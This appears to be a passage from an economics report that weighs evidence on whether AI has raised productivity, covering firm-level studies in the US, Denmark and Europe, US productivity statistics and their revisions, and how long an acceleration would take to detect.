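In the British part of the four-country survey, firms that used AI were larger, paid higher wages and had higher output per worker. Firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were also more likely to use AI. AI could have caused some of these advantages, but there is a selection problem, because well-run firms also tend to have the money, data and skilled staff to adopt a new technology early.

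Suppose one group of firms sold $220,000 per employee before adopting AI, while firms that didn't adopt it sold $200,000. Two years later, the figures are $231,000 and $208,000. Sales per employee grew by 5 percent at the adopters and 4 percent at the others, so AI can explain at most about 1 point of the adopters' 11 percent lead, assuming that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Comparing only the later figures would wrongly credit AI with the whole lead.

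Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in another. This removes the effect of lasting advantages, such as a good location or a strong brand, but not of advantages that appear at the same time as AI, such as a new chief executive who buys AI tools and also closes unprofitable branches.

Executives' estimates of AI's effect on their own firms avoid the selection problem because they don't require comparing one firm with another, but they depend on the executives' judgement. Studies based on records don't rely on that judgement, but they do face the selection problem.

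### Large listed companies in the United States

Publicly traded American companies must file annual reports, and the law forbids them to mislead investors. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used these reports to measure how far AI had spread through 510 of the largest companies between 2016 and 2025. They extracted the paragraphs about AI and had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (deeply integrated into the business).

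In 2025, 11.4 percent of the companies had reached the top score. The share was 50 percent in technology and 5.7 percent outside technology and finance.

To deal with selection, Yu and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years and removed changes that affected all companies in the same year. The last two columns of the table show their estimates for companies outside the technology sector, relative to showing no sign of AI use.

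| Stage of adoption | Share of all companies, 2025 | Revenue per employee | Net profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of use | 18.1% | – | – |
| Exploration | 15.3% | 4% lower | no clear difference |
| Pilot | 45.2% | 4% lower | 2.7 points lower |
| Used in production | 10.0% | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Deep integration | 11.4% | no clear difference | 12.6 points higher |

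Companies that had integrated AI deeply showed no clear increase in sales per employee. But few companies outside technology have reached this stage, so the estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 percent to a gain of about 7 percent, and a useful gain can't be ruled out.

The profit figures resemble a J-curve, with lower margins early on and higher ones later. But a rise of 12.6 points is implausibly large for an effect of AI alone, given that the average margin was about 12 percent. The early dip also loses statistical significance when companies are compared only with others in the same sector and year. The top score is for companies where AI is a core part of "strategy and financial performance", so a company making good money from AI is more likely to get it. This builds some of the link with profit into the measure.

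A few unusual companies can also change the results. Outside technology, deep adopters at first seemed to have lost market value relative to their assets. Yu and colleagues traced much of this loss to two companies, the dental firm Align Technology and the payroll company Paycom, whose shares had fallen for other reasons. The researchers describe all their results as correlations and note that successful companies may be better able to afford AI.

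### Danish workplaces

Denmark has unusually good data on who uses AI and what happens to them afterwards. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software development, accounting and teaching.

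Humlum and Vestergaard compared adopters with non-adopters before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and checked that the two groups had been on similar trends before the launch. Selection was less of a problem than in most studies, because many similar firms had made different choices about whether to encourage their staff to use chatbots. More productive firms were somewhat more likely to do so, but firm characteristics explained only 1.3 percent of the differences in encouragement within an occupation.

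One study found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours two years after their launch, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Total employment and pay changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces. Employment of young workers had fallen in exposed occupations, as it had in the United States, but AI adopters were not responsible for the fall.

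The study can't show whether these workplaces became more productive, because its data on firms' finances end in 2022. A firm could have produced more with the same hours and kept the extra profit. But the results make it unlikely that chatbots had saved Danish employers in these occupations much labour by the end of 2024.

Work had nevertheless started to change. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41 percent of workers had used them on the job and 7 percent used them daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93 percent had used them and 28 percent used them daily. About 17 percent of users in workplaces with such initiatives had taken on new tasks because of AI, compared with 8 percent of users elsewhere.

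Some of these tasks use up time that AI saves. About 35 percent of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26 percent was fitting AI into existing work. Many teachers, for example, had to detect homework written by AI. This extra work could be the early investment that the J-curve describes, or a lasting burden of using AI.

Most Danish users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took longer breaks. The Bank of Korea, by contrast, concluded that workers mostly took the time as leisure. The Danish answers probably understate leisure somewhat, because people may not like to tell a government statistics office that they are working less.

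### European firms that did gain

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of gains. It combines survey answers with company accounts for more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States, and estimates that adopting AI raises a European firm's labour productivity by 4 percent. The gain seems to come from workers producing more rather than from job cuts, at least in the short run.

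Aldasoro and colleagues tried to keep a European firm's own reasons for adopting AI from distorting their estimate of how AI affects productivity. A well-managed Spanish manufacturer may adopt AI because it is well managed, but its management has no influence on how many similar American manufacturers use AI. The researchers therefore used American adoption rates, which economists would call an instrument, to predict which European firms would adopt AI, then tested whether firms with higher predicted adoption were more productive.

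This works only if the American rate is linked to European productivity through AI adoption alone, which is a strong assumption. The kinds of firms that adopt AI early in America may also benefit from better software or growing demand on both sides of the Atlantic, and the estimated effect of AI would include those gains.

The European estimate of 4 percent is also hard to reconcile with what executives report. If AI users account for all of the 0.29 percent average gain in the four-country survey, they gained about 0.4 percent each, a tenth of the European estimate. The samples and definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a tenfold gap. Either executives miss most of AI's effect on their sales, or the 4 percent includes gains with other causes. Both are plausible, so 4 percent is better treated as a high estimate than as a typical result. It does not conflict with the study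 of listed American companies, which was too imprecise to detect a gain of that size.

Even a real gain for one firm may come at a competitor's expense, so comparing whole industries is a useful check. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that productivity had recently grown faster in industries with higher AI adoption, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth, and industries that use a lot of AI also use a lot of other technology.

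### Signs of a transformation across firms

If AI is transforming firms, the gains should grow with years of use, as the gains from computers did in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's data. The fairest test for AI would group firms by the year they adopted it, compare them after the same number of years of use, and include those that later closed.

There is still little evidence that gains grow over time. Listed companies seem to lose revenue per employee during pilots and recover later, but they do not yet end up ahead. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the Danish study, found no effect on earnings or hours even for early adopters, though they had used chatbots for at most two years. The study of American factories found losses soon after adoption and only small gains over the next four years.

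Gains should also be larger where firms reorganise. Consistent with this, Aldasoro and colleagues report that investment in software, data and training is critical to getting the full benefit of AI. A stricter test is whether AI and reorganisation together raise productivity by more than the sum of their separate effects. If AI alone raised productivity by 1 percent, reorganisation alone by 2 percent and both together by 6 percent, the extra 3 percentage points would come from combining them. If both together raised it by only 3 percent, AI would still be useful, but its benefit would not depend on reorganisation.

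Finally, the gains have to reach ordinary firms, and so far they are uneven. The European gains are concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, the implied American gains are largest in finance and other high-skill services, and two-thirds of the listed companies that use AI most deeply are in technology. A large gain at a few firms does little for the economy unless those firms grow or others copy them. For example, if firms that produce a quarter of all output become 4 percent more productive, total output rises by only 1 percent.

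Even if every firm became 4 percent more productive over ten years, annual productivity growth would rise by 0.4 percentage points, less than half of what earlier general-purpose technologies added.

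## What national statistics show so far

The gains that firms report from AI are too small and uneven to change national productivity much, yet American productivity growth has picked up. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson puts growth in output per hour at about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and about 2.2 percent since mid-2022. Economists disagree about how much of the increase is due to AI.

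The newest official figures, released on November 5, 2026, show that US output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a whole year. The actual rise over the three months was about 0.9 percent. Growth since the same quarter of 2025 is a steadier guide, and it was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

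Growth of 2.1 or 2.2 percent is fast by recent standards, but it is about the average since 1947 and well below the 3.3 percent that the San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026) reports for the business sector between 1996 and 2004.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the starting year. In the March issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), annual productivity growth was 2.1 percent in 2021, −1.5 in 2022, 2.0 in 2023, 3.0 in 2024 and 2.2 in 2025. Average growth through 2025 is therefore about 2.4 percent a year with 2022 as the base year, but only about 1.6 percent with 2020 as the base year. The pandemic explains most of the gap. Average productivity rose in 2020 when restaurants and shops, which produce relatively little per hour, closed, and it fell again when they reopened. Using 2019 as the base year gives 2.2 percent, which is the safest figure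 to compare with the 1.5 percent of 2007–19.

### Where the increase came from

The Bureau of Labor Statistics splits growth in output per hour into contributions from capital deepening, labour quality and total factor productivity (TFP), in percentage points a year. Because of rounding, the parts don't always add up exactly to the total.

| Period | Output per hour | Capital deepening | Labour quality | TFP |
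|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2024 alone | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2025 alone | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Of the 0.7-point acceleration after 2019, TFP accounts for about 0.4 points and capital deepening for about 0.2. Labour quality made no difference.

Little of the capital deepening came from the kind of equipment used in data centres. In 2024, computers and other information-processing equipment added 0.1 percentage points to growth in output per hour, compared with 0.5 points a year in the 1990s. Research and development added 0.3 points, and software and other intellectual property added 0.4. The bureau does not yet have this breakdown for 2025, and its preliminary capital estimate for that year uses six types of asset instead of 90.

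The rise in TFP could be a sign that AI is improving productivity, but TFP also rises when firms use their staff and equipment harder. A restaurant that serves 20 percent more meals on a busy night with the same cooks and ovens has higher measured TFP, even though its methods haven't changed. The San Francisco Fed publishes a series by the economist John Fernald that corrects for this. According to The Overshoot, the series removes the effects of hours, capital, labour quality and the business cycle to estimate the improvement in technology and efficiency.

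Nobody can directly observe how hard firms use their resources, so Fernald infers it largely from changes in hours per worker. The San Francisco Fed's figures for the four quarters to mid-2026 imply the following split.

| Source | Contribution to growth in output per hour (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Capital deepening and labour quality | 0.9 |
| Harder use of staff and equipment | 1.5 |
| TFP after adjusting for harder use | −0.4 |
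| Total | 2.0 |

On this estimate, businesses became slightly less efficient in a year when AI use was still spreading. But one year of the series is weak evidence, because adjusted TFP growth swung from an annual rate of 2.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to −2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and technology doesn't improve and deteriorate that quickly.

The longer record supports the same conclusion. The San Francisco Fed's May 2026 letter, *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, finds that labour productivity has risen since 2022 but that adjusted TFP has not yet shown a similar gain. This suggests that workers have better tools but the economy has not become more efficient overall. Syverson, by contrast, says the pattern he finds for labour productivity also holds for TFP. The official TFP figures support him, but they don't adjust for how hard workers and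 equipment are being used, so much of the disagreement depends on whether one trusts that adjustment.

In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck uses a different method and reaches a similar conclusion to the Fed's letter. He calculates that slower growth in labour inputs can account for the entire pickup in measured TFP, and that technology's contribution was slightly negative. His description fits 2024 and 2025 better than the whole period since 2019. Hours worked hardly grew in those two years, but they grew by 0.5 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, almost as fast as in 2007–19.

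The count of hours worked may be wrong. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* warns that the data used to benchmark employment leave out unauthorised immigrants, many of whom still work. If statisticians understate growth in hours by 0.3 percentage points a year, they overstate productivity growth by the same amount, which would be almost half of the acceleration.

### The argument over AI's share

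In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the gains from AI had begun to appear. New data had lowered the estimate of jobs added in 2025 by 403,000, while he wrote that GDP had grown at a rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. More output from fewer workers means higher productivity. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?*, he estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. According to The Decoder, he believes the United States has moved past the early phase of restructuring and training, which would put the economy on the rising part of the J-curve.

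Later figures weakened his case. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth for 2025 at 2.2 percent, and the August issue of *Productivity and Costs* (2026) lowered it to 2.1. The bureau cut its fourth-quarter estimates more sharply between March and August. It lowered the growth rate of nonfarm output, which makes up about three-quarters of GDP, from 2.6 to 1.3 percent, and productivity growth from 2.8 to 1.6 percent. The missing jobs were also only about a quarter of a percent of American employment.

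Even if all his numbers had held up, they would have shown only that productivity was growing faster, not why. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, wrote the same month that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026). He said a J-curve might explain the delay, but also might not. In March, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful economy-wide link between AI and productivity, though it did find gains of around 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026) reports that Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, concluded in July that AI was not yet driving the surge.

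The most detailed official assessment is a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues, dated November 2026, although they did most of the analysis in June. They judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity growth so far, and attribute the recent pickup mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They think large and lasting effects on productivity are likely, but mostly still to come.

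The timing supports them, because growth had already picked up in mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT launched. Syverson points to another possible cause, which is that Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates at that time. Growth also has not tracked AI use since then. It peaked at 3.0 percent in 2024 and has been close to 2 percent since, while the share of workers using generative AI has kept rising.

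Timing can rule AI out as the original cause of the acceleration, but it can't show that AI contributes nothing now. The boost from new businesses and job changes should fade eventually. If AI is replacing that boost, AI's share of growth could increase while total growth stays at 2.2 percent.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that AI may have added a total of about 0.5 percentage points to productivity since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). He puts average productivity growth over that period at 2.1 percent a year, 0.6 points above the old rate. Over six and a half years, the difference adds up to nearly 4 points, so AI would account for about an eighth of the improvement. If all of AI's contribution came after ChatGPT's launch, it would be around 0.14 points a year.

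Furman based his estimate on judgement rather than a published model, but its size is plausible. It is less than half of the 1.3 percent that Bick and colleagues estimated from workers' reported time savings, and their figure is best treated as an upper limit. Furman expects growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, an increase similar to the effect of earlier general-purpose technologies.

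Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. He told the same reporter that the gains in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP growth had turned negative in 2026. In the official breakdown, however, TFP accounted for half of labour productivity growth in 2024. Mihov's account is much closer to Fernald's adjusted series.

Brynjolfsson also has a long-standing bet on productivity growth with Robert Gordon, who doubted the computer boom. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth outside farming averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Since growth has averaged 2.2 percent so far, about 1 percent a year from now on would be enough. He could therefore win even if growth fell below its rate in the 2010s, so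 a win would be weak evidence about AI's effect.

### Comparing sectors

If AI is raising productivity, growth should have increased most in the sectors that use it most. Syverson tested this by comparing two numbers for each sector of the American economy. One is the share of firms that used AI in 2025, weighted by employment, from the Census Bureau's business survey. The other is the change in the sector's contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25, where:

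contribution = sector's yearly productivity growth × sector's share of all hours worked

Information, finance and professional services use AI most. Mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants use it least.

Sectors that use more AI did see a larger pickup in productivity growth, but the relationship is too weak to rule out chance. Retail weakens it considerably, because its productivity accelerated sharply although few of its firms use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be a coincidence. Syverson rightly treats this second result with caution, because retail's acceleration is real and almost any theory looks better without the observation that fits it worst.

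His measure of contributions also gives large sectors more influence. Suppose productivity growth rises by 3 percentage points in a sector with 2 percent of all hours and by 1 point in a sector with 10 percent. The small sector's contribution rises by 0.06 points, less than the large sector's 0.10. This measure is right for explaining the national total but less suitable for testing whether AI makes its users more productive, since a small sector could gain a great deal and still add little to the total.

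Half of the period from 2019 to 2025 also came before ChatGPT could have had any effect. Remote working, or anything else that favoured office work over construction during the pandemic, would help produce the same pattern.

Soto and colleagues grouped industries by how exposed their work is to AI and followed each group over time. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed groups, but this was already true before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened. A widening gap would be better evidence of AI's effect than the gap itself, because industries such as information have long had faster productivity growth.

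Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis report a more favourable result in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs. The finding becomes less robust when they change their assumptions about when AI became widespread. Nobody knows that date for each industry, so the result is suggestive but can't settle the dispute.

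### Other countries

A technology available everywhere should also raise productivity in other countries that use it as much as the United States does. Workers in the euro area now use AI about as widely as American workers do, but productivity growth there did not pick up as it did in the United States in the early years of generative AI. Output per hour in the euro area barely grew between the end of 2019 and 2024.

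This makes it harder to credit AI with most of the American pickup, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect in Europe. European firms faced a severe rise in energy prices in 2022, and many kept staff they did not fully need when demand weakened. Both would have held down output per hour. Bick and colleagues found a link between AI adoption and productivity growth across industries in both economies. If AI is behind that link, it could be helping each economy by a similar amount while other forces widen the gap between them.

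### Spending on AI and efficiency from AI

Soto and colleagues estimated how much the AI building boom itself has added to GDP by adding up the growth contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracting an estimate for imports. These categories contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026, with software and computers adding the most. The net effect varied greatly from quarter to quarter, and sharp rises in imports offset much of the investment.

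All of these categories include spending on things unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers and accounting software. The method also relies on an assumption about what share of each category firms import. It shows that AI investment matters for growth, but not precisely how much.

Data-centre construction has much less effect on output per hour than on GDP, because it adds hours of work as well as output. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on imported servers. The remaining $3 billion is American output. If that output takes 30 million hours to produce, it comes to $100 an hour. In an economy that already produces $100 an hour, GDP rises by $3 billion and average productivity doesn't change. Productivity would rise only if the work produced more per hour than the average job.

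Finished data centres add to capital deepening. In Fernald's series, capital grew at an annual rate of 3.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2.9 percent in the previous three quarters. Because capital earns about 40 percent of income, the extra 0.3 percentage points would add around 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth if it lasted.

Companies that sell AI can also raise the national average for output per hour by themselves, as computer makers did in the 1990s. Carollo and colleagues report that developers of AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's sales. A developer with few employees and large sales to consumers and foreign customers has very high output per hour, even if none of those customers works any faster.

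Rising prices make the spending harder to interpret. According to Carollo and colleagues, the boom has raised the prices of memory chips and other data-centre inputs enough to affect overall inflation. Some of the growth in AI spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more equipment. Software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because the programs now include AI features. If statisticians record such improvements as price increases, they understate the software industry's output and productivity.

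Furman thinks AI has so far affected the American economy mainly by adding to demand, though its effect on what the economy can produce may be growing. A slowdown in data-centre construction would help to separate the two effects. If data-centre investment stopped growing and productivity growth stayed high, spending could no longer explain that productivity growth.

### How long it takes to detect an acceleration

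Even if the National Bureau of Economic Research and the Federal Reserve agreed on every figure above, they could still be unable to tell whether AI had raised productivity growth by half a percentage point, because annual growth varies too much. A simple calculation shows how long one would have to wait to detect such a change.

The average of several years' growth has a random error that shrinks with the square root of the number of years. By the usual statistical standard, chance should produce a difference as large as the one observed no more than 5 percent of the time. This gives:

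years needed ≈ (1.96 × s ÷ d)²

Here d is the acceleration in percentage points, and s is the standard deviation of annual growth. The standard deviation was roughly 1 point in the 2010s and rose to about 1.75 points in 2021–25, mostly because of the fall in 2022.

For an acceleration of 0.5 points and the lower value of s, the wait is (1.96 × 1 ÷ 0.5)², or about 15 years. Even after that wait, the test would detect the acceleration only about half the time, because random variation can make the measured acceleration smaller than the true one. The last column shows the wait for an 80% chance of detection, calculated using 2.8 instead of 1.96.

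| True acceleration (points a year) | Years needed if s = 1 | Years needed if s = 1.75 | Years for a four-in-five chance if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 47 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If AI began adding half a point to annual growth in output per hour in 2023, the effect might not be detectable in national figures until the end of 2037. The acceleration of 0.7 points since mid-2022 would need to last about eight years to pass the test, and it has lasted a little over four. Growth of 5 percent a year, the lower end of what Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's definition of transformative AI implies, would be 3.5 points above the old rate and would stand out almost immediately. Current data can therefore rule out an effect of that size, but not an effect like those of earlier general-purpose technologies in their first years.

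The calculation is optimistic in treating the old growth rate as known exactly. The 1.5 percent for 2007–19 is an average of twelve years, with a margin of error of almost 0.6 points. If that were the only period available for comparison, no amount of new data would be enough to detect a half-point change. The calculation also assumes that each year's growth is independent of the last. An average takes fewer years to become precise if good years tend to follow bad ones, and more if good years come in long runs.

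Quarterly figures don't shorten the wait, because they are much noisier. The San Francisco Fed's letter instead treats the economy as switching between periods of high and low growth. It finds no strong evidence of a switch yet, though it notes a resemblance to the mixed signals at the start of the 1990s boom. The letter says such a change is "usually only obvious with the benefit of some hindsight" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

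Revisions add to the uncertainty, as the official figures from the past year show.

| Figure | First reported | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, fourth quarter of 2025 (annual rate) | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Productivity growth, first quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Productivity growth, second quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Productivity growth, 2024 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
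| Average productivity growth since the end of 2019 | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The last two changes came mainly from a new count of hours worked, with no change in output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) also raised its estimate of TFP growth for private business in 2024 from 1.3 to 1.5 percent, and has since raised it to 1.6. A revision of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points is around half of the effect that researchers are trying to find.

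### What consumers gain outside GDP

A free chatbot that helps someone fill in a tax return adds almost nothing to GDP and could lower it if that person would otherwise have paid an accountant.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated this hidden value in 2025 by asking Americans to choose between keeping generative AI and giving it up for a month in return for money. Users wanted about $98 on average. Multiplying that by roughly 82 million adult users and twelve months gives a benefit of about $97 billion for 2024, many times what American consumers and businesses paid the main AI companies.

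This is a large sum for a new product but only about 0.3 percent of American GDP. Even if all of it counted as output, it would have added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The value has probably risen since, as more people use better models.

The estimate is also uncertain. People often demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and some of the value they get from a chatbot replaces value they already got from free web searches. It is also unfair to add the hidden benefits of AI to GDP while leaving out those of everything else, including tap water and antibiotics, which are worth far more to people than they cost. The estimate shows that AI gives consumers benefits that productivity figures don't include, but these are too small to amount to an unmeasured transformation of the economy.

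### Traces in the labour market

AI might show up in hiring before productivity. The clearest signs are among young people in jobs that AI can partly do. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that employers are hiring fewer young workers rather than laying them off.

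Other evidence is less clear. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but describe the overall effects as small and mixed. In Denmark, AI adopters were not responsible for the fall in young workers' employment. Highfill and Samuels's main model even links AI to a shift towards younger and less educated workers.

If firms produced the same amount with fewer beginners, output per hour would rise, but part of the gain would count as higher labour quality, because the remaining workers would be more experienced. Labour quality contributed 0.4 points to productivity growth in 2025, up from 0.3 the year before. An increase is consistent with this effect, but a change of 0.1 could easily be due to rounding.

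Labour's share of business output has also fallen, to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, one of the lowest levels since records began in 1947. Over the past year, hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.1 percent. A rising share for capital is one of Nordhaus's signs of an approaching acceleration, though it can have other causes.
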